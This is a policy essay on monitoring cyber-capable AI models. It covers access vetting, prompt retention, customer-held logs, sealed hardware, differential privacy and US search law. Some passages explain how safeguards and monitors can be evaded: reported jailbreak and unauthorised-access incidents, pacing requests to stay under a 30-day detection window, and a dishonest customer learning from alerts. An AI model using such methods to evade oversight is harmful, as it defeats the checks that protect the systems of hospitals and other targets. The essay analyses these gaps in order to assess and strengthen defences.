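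This suits a small hospital that wants its software repaired and has nobody who could direct a model, but it suits an independent researcher much less, because research means asking questions that the tool's designer did not expect. It also makes small organisations depend on approved vendors. In OpenAI's version, the partner firm does not pass its access to the model on to the customer.

### The ban on foreign nationals in June 2026

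The broadest exclusion so far was based on nationality, not on what users had done or how well they could protect a model. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no detail about the security concern, and officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* cited a second reported reason, that unauthorised people had got into restricted models. Customers who had followed the rules may therefore have lost access partly because of other people's violations.

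Better identity checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans instead of disabling both models for everyone. Its current checks would not be enough, because it accepts driving licences, which usually do not prove citizenship. Business customers would have had a similar problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can apply when a company's foreign employees reach a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an AI agent. A hospital with one foreign analyst might have had to redesign its systems to keep using the model.

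Identity records that a company collects to keep criminals out can also help a government shut out people who have done nothing wrong. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, the government could have excluded foreigners without affecting American customers, and might have felt less pressure to change course.

The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls four days later. According to Anthropic, its stricter classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards. Fable 5 then returned worldwide, but FedScoop reported in July that Mythos 5 was still open only to a group approved by the government. Sobhan (2026) reports in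 *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Whether monitoring allows wider access

The June ban is a good argument for monitoring, because it shows what a government may do when it does not trust a model's safeguards. Anthropic does not think any developer can currently make a model impossible to trick. It defended Fable 5 by arguing that the safeguards made most tricks narrow or hard to find, and that monitoring would quickly catch any that worked. The company gave this monitoring as its reason for storing customers' data for 30 days. A developer that keeps records and can use them to detect and stop misuse can admit users it is less sure about, because it does not have to judge each one correctly at the start.

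Homeland Security News Wire went further and argued that as many defenders as possible should have these tools, even if some attackers get them too. Monitoring makes that risk easier to accept because the provider can remove the attackers it notices. But it often notices them late. The groups in Anthropic's September report had stolen data before the company stopped them.

It is also hard to say how much of the wider access since April is due to monitoring. In August, Anthropic attributed most of it to classifiers and to tools that hide the model from the user. Some exempt customers use the programme without any stored prompts, so Anthropic evidently does not consider stored records essential for every customer. The evidence supports the more modest claim that monitoring is one of several safeguards that together make it unnecessary to limit access to a short list of customers.

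### Whether identity checks favour large firms and fail against thieves

Critics can argue that identity checks burden honest users while attackers borrow someone else's access. The first claim is partly true, because a bank or large software company already has certificates, managed devices and a named testing team, while a small competitor has to acquire them. Developers may also be judging their own competitors, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell security products. Advocates of differential access suggested that an independent body could vet applicants instead, which would reduce this conflict of interest and might let one approval count with several developers. Independent vetting would not help people who are shut out because of their documents or country.

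The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview by guessing the model's web address on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it to selected partners. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group also used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor. Fortune (2026) reported on April 23 that the group still had access and had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

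Both the access check and the monitoring failed. For about two weeks, outsiders used one of the most closely restricted AI models in the world, and Anthropic did not cut them off. They were reportedly not attacking anybody, so a classifier looking for dangerous requests might have found none. To notice them, Anthropic would have had to compare every account using the model with the list of people who were supposed to have access.

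Stricter credential rules would prevent some thefts of access and limit how long others last. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks. If the key had expired after seven days, they would have lost access then unless they could steal the next one. A physical security key makes it much harder to log in with a stolen password from another country. Neither measure would stop an insider like the contractor, whose access was genuine, or an attack that takes only a few hours. Identity checks are worth having against casual offenders and banned users, but a provider still needs to monitor the people it has approved.

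On access, the third premise holds reasonably well for defenders in established organisations, who can now use models that only a few dozen groups had in April. It is weaker for independent researchers who need to write exploits, people in excluded countries, and applicants whom an automated check has rejected by mistake. Most of the restrictions on these groups come from identity checks and limits on what each access level allows. Monitoring itself excludes a smaller group, those who cannot let a provider keep prompts that contain other people's secrets.

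## Keeping customers' prompts private while looking for misuse

Some organisations could pass every identity check and still be unable to use a monitored model, because their prompts contain secrets they have promised to keep. The third premise in the case for monitoring covers these organisations' privacy as well as their access. How much privacy a customer loses depends mostly on who stores its prompts, for how long, and who can read them. Anthropic and OpenAI revised their rules on storing and accessing prompts in the second half of 2026.

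### What a stored prompt can reveal

A model has to read software to repair it, so when the hospital's analyst asks one to check the booking system, the prompt contains source code. The answer may describe a flaw that nobody has repaired and include code that exploits it. Analysts also paste in error logs and configuration files, which can contain passwords, API keys or patients' names. An AI agent may expose more than a person would, because it opens files as it works and the analyst may never learn which ones it sent.

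Much of the information in customers' prompts belongs to someone else. A security-testing firm's prompts describe weaknesses in its clients' systems, and patients have no say in which AI company receives their hospital's logs. Customers in regulated industries told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. They also objected to the paperwork, because a business that lets another company store its data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts.

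Stored prompts from users of cyber-capable models are a target for thieves. Models find flaws faster than maintainers repair them, so a month of prompts from a team looking for flaws could amount to a list of ways into other people's systems. A thief with that list might not need a cyber-capable model. The most sensitive records may also be kept the longest, because Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations with its most capable models after 30 days but can keep flagged ones for longer, and penetration testers, who write exploits as part of their job, probably cause many of the flags.

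Anthropic's September report showed that thieves already target AI companies, and the Hacktron researchers broke into OpenAI. Neither account mentions stolen monitoring logs, so the danger to the logs is an inference from their value. Anthropic's restrictions on its reviewers protect customers mainly against curious or dishonest employees. Eligible organisations can also encrypt the stored data with keys they manage themselves, so that a thief who copied the files would need the key as well.

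### The dispute over 30-day retention

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, it began requiring that all prompts and answers from the two models be stored for 30 days. The requirement changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Businesses with zero data retention had to give it up for the new models or stay with older ones. Anthropic argued that its classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests.

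Customers complained on social media about Anthropic's data retention rule, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The rule stayed unpopular even after Anthropic said it would not apply a similar one to its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. In mid-August, Anthropic still called the rule essential for catching sophisticated attacks, despite the risk to its business.

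OpenAI did not adopt it. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it designed to find patterns across conversations without giving its staff access to them. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that Anthropic was building automated monitoring for data that stayed on the customer's own infrastructure, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Anthropic announced this system on September 1 as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. Competition probably sped up Anthropic's work, but OpenAI's preview can't have been the only cause, because Anthropic had already been working on the design with more than 100 customers.

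At the start of December, 30-day retention is still Anthropic's default for every Fable and Mythos model since version 5, including the two it added on November 9. The temporary exemption continues for eligible organisations that use Fable in internal applications. Metz reported that Anthropic planned to release an early version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on November 23. By November 28 it was open to business customers as a beta, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Customers who use it must still keep their prompts for 30 days, but can do so in their own cloud accounts.

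OpenAI also stores API traffic for up to 30 days by default and offers zero data retention to customers it approves. It began introducing Private Safety Processing in September. On November 25 it started testing another system, Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts from OpenAI even while the model processes them.

None of this helps people with individual accounts. Axios reported that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. An independent researcher who enters details of an unpatched flaw on one of those plans might have much less control over what happens to that information than a bank's security team that enters the same details into the same model.

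### Four ways to handle the records

The table compares the main designs. By default, both companies hold the logs themselves. Customers hold the logs under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and under OpenAI's combination of zero data retention with Private Safety Processing.

| Design | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | Who can read it | What the provider learns | Who investigates an alert |
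| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider-held logs | Provider, or the cloud company hosting the model | Usually whoever stores the text; sometimes the customer | Approved reviewers, usually after a flag | The full text of flagged conversations | Provider |
| Zero data retention with single-request checks | Nobody, with some exceptions | No stored text to encrypt | Nobody, once processing ends | The result of each check | Customer, from any logs it keeps |
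| Customer-held logs with automated review | Customer | Customer | Customer's staff; provider's software during a scan | That there is an alert, and at OpenAI its category and severity | Customer |
| Provider-held encrypted logs closed to staff | Provider | Customer, in the version OpenAI previewed | Provider's software during a scan | Category and severity of an alert | Customer, from its own records |

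Some data can remain even under zero data retention. To speed up repeated requests, OpenAI can hold encrypted data derived from a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours. It also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can check them. Some features, including uploaded files and stored conversations, may still keep a customer's data. Anthropic's zero data retention may not cover what other companies' websites receive when the model searches the web. These gaps matter more for an AI agent that works with files and outside tools than for a business that only sends and receives plain text, which they hardly affect.

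Checks that look at one request at a time would probably miss the connection between Monday's question about the booking software and Thursday's about remote access. The other three designs keep some text so that software can find such connections, and they differ mainly in who controls that text.

Customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can choose any combination of three protections: storing the data themselves, using their own encryption keys, and having review fully automated. A hospital that chose only the first would keep its logs in its own cloud account, but Anthropic's staff could presumably still review a flagged conversation. Cost is a minor consideration for most customers. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

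OpenAI has described two arrangements for keeping logs closed to its staff. In August it said it was developing storage on its own servers under keys that only the customer would control. Its current rules include a related option, Private Retention, in which OpenAI keeps encrypted logs and promises that nobody will review them unless the law requires it. OpenAI can impose this on a particular customer, with written notice, by making a model ineligible for zero data retention. The rules do not specify who holds the key, which matters because if the customer held the only one, OpenAI could not read the text even under a legal order. The legal exception might cover only the images that OpenAI has to report, or it might mean that OpenAI can decrypt everything. Under the rules, the logs may also contain only flagged content and a sample of requests, so an ordinary conversation that becomes significant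 a week later might not be there.

### How software can search text that staff cannot read

Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the key can read it. A classifier cannot find an attack in scrambled text, so software has to decrypt the conversations before searching them. A provider that promises its staff cannot read the logs is therefore promising to keep the key from its employees while letting a program use it.

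Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, outlined the system to Metz. The customer stores its prompts and answers under its own key. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes. During a scan, the software must be able to use the key, decrypt a batch of conversations in the machine's memory and compare them. If it finds something, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the data. In its September announcement, Anthropic had mentioned only the customer's alert, so the system gives the company more to act on than the announcement suggested.

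OpenAI would learn from an alert such as "exploit development, high" that somebody was using the hospital's account to write exploits, but not for which software. A sudden run of severe alerts from a browser maker might still suggest that its engineers had found a serious flaw, though a thief would learn far less from the alerts than from the conversations.

A customer who holds the key can withdraw it. A good key-management system also records each time a program uses the key, so the customer can spot decryption at unexpected times. But the record doesn't show what the program did with the text afterwards. A programming mistake or a careless update could copy a password into an error report that goes back to the provider. To rule that out, somebody would have to inspect the software and then confirm that the inspected version is the one running.

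A prompt is also exposed before anybody stores a log, because the model has to process it to answer, ordinarily on a server controlled by the provider or a cloud company. Even a customer with its own storage and keys relies on a promise that nobody will copy the prompt during those few seconds or minutes.

### An attack spread over 90 days

A 30-day limit on storage protects customers, but it gives an attacker who works slowly a way to avoid detection. Suppose an attacker asks a model one question a day about a hospital for 90 days. In the first month they study its software, in the second they write exploits, and in the third they break in. A monitor searches only the last 30 days, so each search covers at most 30 of the 90 questions.

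On day 90, the 30-day window covers days 61 to 90, so it contains the requests about breaking in but none of those in which the intruder studied the software or wrote the exploits. If an attacker spreads n requests evenly over T days, a window of W days contains about n × W / T of them, which here is 30 of the 90. A monitor that needed 40 related requests to raise an alert would never raise one with this window, but would raise one on day 40 with a 90-day window.

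The monitor can still connect some of the steps. Two requests appear in the same window if they are no more than 29 days apart, which is true of 2,175 of the 4,005 pairs, or about 54%. The monitor could link an exploit to a break-in a week later, but not the first request to the last.

The window also forces attackers to slow down. Suppose the monitor raises an alert at 20 related requests. An intruder who sent one a day would trigger it on day 20. To stay below the limit at an even pace, they could send 19 requests every 30 days, so their 90 requests would take about 142 days. The hospital might well have repaired the flaw by then. An automated campaign of 3,000 requests would take about 13 years at that pace. These thresholds are invented, and a real monitor would also consider what the requests contain, but the result probably holds more widely. A short window is a serious obstacle to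 automated campaigns like the one Anthropic caught in 2025, but a much smaller one to an expert who needs only a dozen well-chosen answers.

A provider could lengthen the window to 90 days, but then anyone who stole the store would get three months of prompts instead of one. It could also delete the text on time and keep something smaller, such as a running count of each account's security requests about the same target. In the example, the count would reach 40 on day 40, and a reviewer could still read the latest 30 requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system has to remember something to detect behaviour over time. A count is much less sensitive than source code, but it still records an interest in a named organisation, and the provider cannot later run a better detector on the deleted prompts.

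The 30-day limit also has exceptions. If a classifier flags one of the intruder's early requests, Anthropic can keep that conversation longer, and OpenAI can keep logs longer when reasonably necessary to protect other people from harm. A customer that stores its own logs can presumably keep them for as long as it likes, which would help it investigate a break-in it discovers in the third month. None of this helps with an intruder who uses their own account and has attracted no attention by day 30.

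### When the customer is the attacker

Criminals could run a registered security firm that passes the provider's checks on customers and keeps its own logs. Each alert the firm receives includes details of the conversations that caused it, so the criminals could learn what the detector flags and rephrase their next attempt. They might also delete or edit conversations before the next scan, unless the scanning software can detect that some are missing.

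The provider, OpenAI, also gets an alert, but it sees only the category and severity, which would look the same for a criminal and an honest tester. When attacks are rare, most alerts are likely to be false, so a provider that closed accounts after a single alert would shut out far more defenders than criminals. A series of severe alerts is better evidence, but penetration testers would produce those too.

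The provider can ask the firm to share the conversations. An honest firm might agree and show the contract for the test, or it might refuse because the contract forbids disclosure. A criminal firm could hand over an edited version. To detect edits, the provider could store a hash of each conversation when it takes place. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Anthropic already keeps hashed prompts for a limited time under zero data retention, to recognise prompts that a customer has sent before, so storing hashes as a safeguard also looks compatible with zero data retention. A matching hash would prove that the text was genuine, but not that the hospital had agreed to the test.

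OpenAI has a stronger measure, which it calls Safety Retention. It can end zero data retention for a particular customer on particular models when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff can then read conversations that classifiers flag. The customer can be a hospital with a healthcare contract, so these conversations might include patient data. But OpenAI has promised to notify the customer in writing beforehand, and a criminal firm would probably respond by stopping or moving to another company's model. The notice might end the misuse on OpenAI's service, but staff would gain few new records to investigate and could not recover earlier conversations that OpenAI never kept. Anthropic can likewise withdraw its temporary exemption after misuse.

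An entirely criminal customer is probably rare among the banks and large companies that helped design these systems. A dishonest employee or a stolen login is more likely, and in those cases the alert goes to colleagues who want to stop the attack. This still fails if the offender is the person who reads the alerts. A large bank can send alerts to two separate teams, but a hospital with one security analyst can't. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and a small organisation may not have anyone to check it at weekends.

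Gogia said in August that the companies differed over evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep only the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way towards OpenAI's position, at least for eligible customers. This is good for those customers' privacy, but the people most at risk from a dishonest customer are its targets, who have no part in the agreement. It is in their interest for the provider to keep the logs of any firm whose honesty it has little reason to trust. Anthropic partly does this in its programme for security professionals, with exceptions for some organisations.

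### Sealed hardware and private statistics

Confidential computing is meant to protect text while a program is using it. The processor isolates the program and encrypts its memory, so that even the people who run the machine cannot read it. Before sending any data, the customer's software checks an attestation, the hardware's cryptographic evidence of which program is running, and sends nothing if that program is not an approved version. Apple uses a similar approach for Siri requests that it processes in the cloud, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*.

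OpenAI's Private Inference would use sealed hardware to protect prompts while the model reads them, when customer-held storage leaves them exposed. If the safety checks also ran inside that hardware, OpenAI could run the model and look for misuse while receiving only alerts. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that only a small group of business customers has the system so far, that OpenAI is still adding the computing capacity it needs, and that there is no date for general release.

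An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. A scanner that copied passwords into its alerts would pass the check if it were on the approved list. Customers therefore need somebody they trust to read the code. They also rely on the chip maker, because a hardware flaw could expose everything inside. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on this technology, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining difficulties. The provider has to update its detectors as attackers change their methods, and each new version needs a fresh inspection. Waiting for the inspection leaves the detector out of date, but customers who accept updates automatically are back to trusting the provider. Appeals are difficult because OpenAI's staff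 cannot correct a false alert about a conversation they are unable to read.

Differential privacy protects people in a different way, by limiting what anyone can learn about them from published statistics. Let D be a set of records that includes one particular user, and D′ the same set without that user. A method M of producing statistics has ε-differential privacy if, for every set of possible results S,

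P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 1, that factor is about 2.7. The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise to each count. Noise of a few units hardly affects a count of 10,000 users who asked about web design, but it can hide whether two people or none asked about a certain hospital. Many practical systems use a slightly weaker definition that allows a very small probability of exceeding the limit.

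Google engineers described a system in October 2025 that combines both methods to study how people use AI features. A person's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the processing steps that Google may apply to it. A key service, also running in sealed hardware, releases the key only to programs that carry out those steps. Inside the hardware, a language model sorts free text into categories, and another program counts them and adds noise. Only the noisy totals leave the hardware, and outsiders can check that the system handles all the data this way. Anthropic's Clio also sorts conversations by topic, but it relies on minimum group sizes and on a model to leave out private details. Neither safeguard gives a mathematical limit on what the results reveal about one person.

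A provider could use a system like Google's to measure how many customers ask for help with exploits, or how many harmless programmers a new classifier interrupts, without its staff reading any prompts. It could not use the published totals to find an attacker. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the totals suggest that a particular attacker is present. By the earlier formula, with ε at 1, the alarm's true positive rate can be at most 2.7 times its false positive rate. If it goes off 1% of the time when the attacker is absent, it can go off at most 2.7% of the time when the attacker is present. A smaller ε gives honest users and attackers the same additional protection.

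Software has to examine individual accounts to find offenders, so only the first of the two methods, combined with encryption, can help. Together they can prevent a provider's employees from casually reading the logs and make copied files useless to a thief who lacks the key. They cannot ensure that the detector works, that an alert's category is correct, or that the provider acts on the alert. A customer that cannot inspect the code also has to trust the provider's account of what leaves the sealed hardware. Private Inference is still in a small trial, so nearly all customers have only the provider's word, and sometimes a cloud company's, that nobody copies their prompts while the model is processing them.

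For a bank with its own security team, access to these models seems worth the remaining loss of privacy, and the banks that worked with Anthropic on the design evidently thought so. A small hospital can get the same protection in principle, but it may have nobody to respond to the alerts. Individual researchers get the worst terms, because they have to let the provider keep logs of their prompts whatever those prompts contain, and some of them know about flaws that would be very valuable to a thief.

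## What governments may see: reporting duties, record-keeping and search law

A hospital that stores its own logs under its own encryption keys may still have to show them to the police. Part of the third premise in the case for monitoring is that the loss of liberty is acceptable. The size of that loss depends mainly on which officials can get the records, for what purpose, and whether a judge has to agree first.

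### Four powers that proposals tend to merge

A government that wants to use monitoring against hackers could claim any of four powers. It could obtain a named user's records through legal process, such as a warrant. It could also require providers to keep records, to report suspicious users, or to search for suspicious use.

| Power | What the provider has to do | What officials get | Closest US example |
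| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining a named user's records | Hand over data from one account | That user's records, after a formal demand | Warrants served on OpenAI and xAI |
| Requiring records | Keep data it might otherwise delete | Nothing, until they make a separate demand | Banks' records of customers and transactions |
| Requiring reports | Tell an authority about suspicious use it has found | Information on people they may never have heard of | Reports of child sexual abuse material |
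| Requiring searches | Examine everyone's activity for signs of crime | Whatever the searches find, if there is also a duty to report | Banks' systems for monitoring transactions |

A warrant for a named user's records affects one suspect, while compulsory searching by providers affects every customer. The powers also depend on each other, so a government that adopts one has a reason to want another. A warrant for a user's prompts is useless if the provider has deleted them, and a duty to report achieves little if the provider never looks for anything to report.

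### What US providers may disclose and police may demand

The main American statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that the Act limits companies' access to their users' communications, with exceptions for consent, ordinary business activities and protecting the company's own rights and property. Companies usually claim consent through their privacy policies, though critics often question whether that is enough. A developer can therefore generally monitor its own service.

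Separate rules govern reports to the police. The Stored Communications Act, the part of the Act that FindLaw reproduces, bars a company that serves the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications unless an exception applies. One exception covers emergencies involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. If a reviewer believed that a customer was about to shut down the hospital's intensive care unit with ransomware, the provider could call the police at once. If the customer was stealing patient records to sell, there might be no physical danger, and the provider would have to rely on the customer's consent or argue that it was protecting its own rights or property.

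The Act restricts sharing between companies less than sharing with the government. A provider may give customer records, but not the contents of communications, to anyone outside government. Anthropic could therefore probably give a banned user's payment details to OpenAI more easily than to the FBI, subject to its own privacy promises.

Police may need anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the data they demand. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that they need a warrant for prompts and answers. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications, and they have counted search queries as contents. Federal investigators cited the Act when they applied for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, though Pfefferkorn concedes that they may have copied the wording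 from a template. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant for content. xAI's policy is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

The legal status of classifier labels is less clear. The Act defines contents to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A label such as "exploit development, high" describes what a user asked for, so it arguably counts as contents, whereas a payment record or a count of requests does not. If a court disagreed, police could get the labels without a warrant, which would weaken the privacy protection of monitoring systems that show the provider only labels.

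Investigators can also stop a provider from deleting records. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained that a provider must preserve an account's records for up to 180 days on request while investigators seek a court order. The court held that such requests, which don't need a judge's approval, were not an unreasonable seizure. A request can therefore suspend Anthropic's 30-day deletion for a suspect, but it cannot recover prompts that the provider never stored.

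So far, police have rarely asked AI companies for user data. OpenAI disclosed data from just over 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, according to *Разговорите с ChatGPT могат да стигнат до съда* in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. But such requests can grow quickly. Google received 982 warrants in 2018 for the locations of all phones near a crime, and more than 11,000 in 2020.

### How constitutional protection has changed

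The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant based on probable cause. In the 1970s the Supreme Court excluded a lot of information from this protection. It held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that a telephone customer had none in the numbers he dialled. The Court reasoned that both customers had voluntarily given the information to a company. Applied strictly, this "third-party doctrine" would remove Fourth Amendment protection from every prompt sent to an AI company.

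Courts have since narrowed the third-party doctrine, the rule that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had used. It reasoned that such records reveal a great deal about a person's life, and that people who need a phone do not really choose to share them.

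The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a robbery had used a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones near the building. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that users had given up their privacy by letting Google store it. The Court rejected both arguments. Justice Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." She compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

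*Chatrie* makes it harder to argue that users give up all privacy by typing into a company's model, although the case is not about AI. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, caution that chat logs are not location data, so lawyers will also need *Warshak*, which protects the contents of messages but binds only the courts of one region.

### How security logs differ from personal chats

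De Mello Barreto identifies three factors that courts have drawn from *Carpenter*: how revealing the information is, how much it covers, and whether its collection is inescapable and automatic.

Personal chats can be revealing because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and fears. The logs of a cyber-capable model more often contain source code, scan results and commands. A judge might see these as closer to the bank records in *Miller* than to a diary, especially if the customer is a company. But a hospital's logs may include patients' data, and an independent researcher's prompts can show how they think through a problem.

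An AI agent's log can also be more complete than a chat, because it may record every command and file for weeks, but it usually covers one job rather than a person's whole life. Limiting storage to 30 days probably would not take the records outside the Fourth Amendment's protection, since the Court refused in *Chatrie* to exempt even two hours of data.

It is harder to say whether the collection is inescapable. Nobody has to use a model to write exploits, and approved professionals accept terms that disclose the monitoring, whereas the Google users in *Chatrie* had received no clear explanation of how often the company would record their location. But a tester who lets Anthropic review prompts has not agreed to let the police read them. Collection is also partly automatic when an agent chooses which files to open. If attackers routinely use these models, a security team may have no realistic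 alternative to using them.

Constitutional protection therefore seems somewhat weaker for security logs than for personal chats. This may matter little in ordinary investigations, because if Pfefferkorn is right about the Stored Communications Act, police need a warrant for the contents even if they are impersonal. It would matter much more if Congress changed the Act or created a special reporting system for hacking.

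### Rulings on AI conversations

In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found that federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. In July, Suarez and Mieczkowski still knew of no Supreme Court ruling on the question. Judges have ruled on related questions, sometimes against users.

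In June, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records, though the defendant may still object to the use of particular items. In February, another Manhattan judge ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Claude. One reason was that Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data to government authorities, according to Mondaq's *The Claude Transcript Problem*. Agents had found the conversations while searching the defendant's home with a warrant, so the judge did not have to decide whether agents could have demanded them from Anthropic without one.

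Confidentiality may also depend on the kind of account. *Heppner* concerned a consumer product, and Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* notes that a court might reach a different result for a closed business system. In January a California federal judge dismissed a trade-secret claim because the plaintiff had developed her ideas in OpenAI's public tool, which meant voluntarily sharing them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* points out that this ruling did not cover business contracts either. A hospital with a negotiated contract may therefore have a stronger claim to confidentiality than a researcher with a personal subscription.

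A New York state judge was more protective and blocked an attempt to obtain a user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit because the records were legal research for the case, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

Police can also start with a prompt and look for the person who wrote it. In the 2025 case against an unknown suspect, an undercover investigator learned that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the account that had sent that prompt. That warrant sought one person, but police investigating a hospital hack might want to identify everyone who had asked a model about the flaw the intruder used. Most of those people would probably be testers, researchers and the software's own engineers. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that geofence warrants were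 unconstitutional general searches. State supreme courts disagree about similar demands based on search terms, according to NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, a guide for criminal defence lawyers.

### What bank reports have achieved

Supporters of compulsory monitoring can cite the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to keep records of customers and transactions and to report some transactions to the government. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, and de Mello Barreto identifies three features that helped the Act's case: officials needed legal process to get the stored records, the duties covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear link to law enforcement. Banks also run systems to detect suspicious activity, so their duties combine record-keeping, reporting and something close to compulsory searching.

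Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, about 12,870 a day, and 20.5 million reports of large cash transactions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that collects these reports. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* gives a total of 4.8 million suspicious activity reports for the next year.

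Investigators do use these two kinds of report. About 15.4% of active FBI investigations in fiscal 2023 were directly linked to them (RegReport, 2024). Criminal investigators at the US tax agency, the IRS, use bank filings in almost all their cases (Bramwell, 2026, *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*). The IRS says that teams reviewing the reports around the country seized $385.4 million over three fiscal years. At roughly 4.7 million suspicious activity reports a year, that is less than $30 a report, though this figure excludes convictions and seizures by other investigators.

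These figures do not show that the reports started the investigations. With some 25 million filings a year, many suspects would appear in the files anyway. The figures also do not show how many reports described innocent customers, who usually never find out because the law forbids banks from telling them.

A similar duty could easily flood officials with false reports about hacking. If the provider in the earlier example, with its false positive rate of 1%, had to forward every alert, officials would receive about 1,440 reports a day, of which about 13 would concern real attacks. Human review would remove many of the false alerts. But if the law punished providers for failing to report and not for reporting mistakenly, the provider would have good reason to forward doubtful cases.

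The bank rulings are also an uncertain precedent for AI. The Supreme Court upheld banks' reporting and record-keeping duties in 1974, and two years later it held that customers have no expectation of privacy in their bank records. If *Chatrie* protects prompts, a law that copied the bank system for AI would be much harder to defend in court.

The scheme that lets banks share suspicions with each other would be easier to apply to AI developers. More than 6,100 institutions had registered for it by fiscal 2024. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), 48,223 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing, about 1% of the total. Developers could use a similar scheme to recognise an attacker who moves from Claude to Gemini after a ban, without sending the government every customer's records.

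### Why a duty to report can discourage looking

American providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to law enforcement. Providers face substantial fines if they fail to report material they know about, but the law does not require them to look for it. In *Rosenow*, a man convicted of child exploitation offences argued that Yahoo and Facebook had acted as government agents when they searched his accounts. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. De Mello Barreto quotes its reasoning that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because providers are free not to search.

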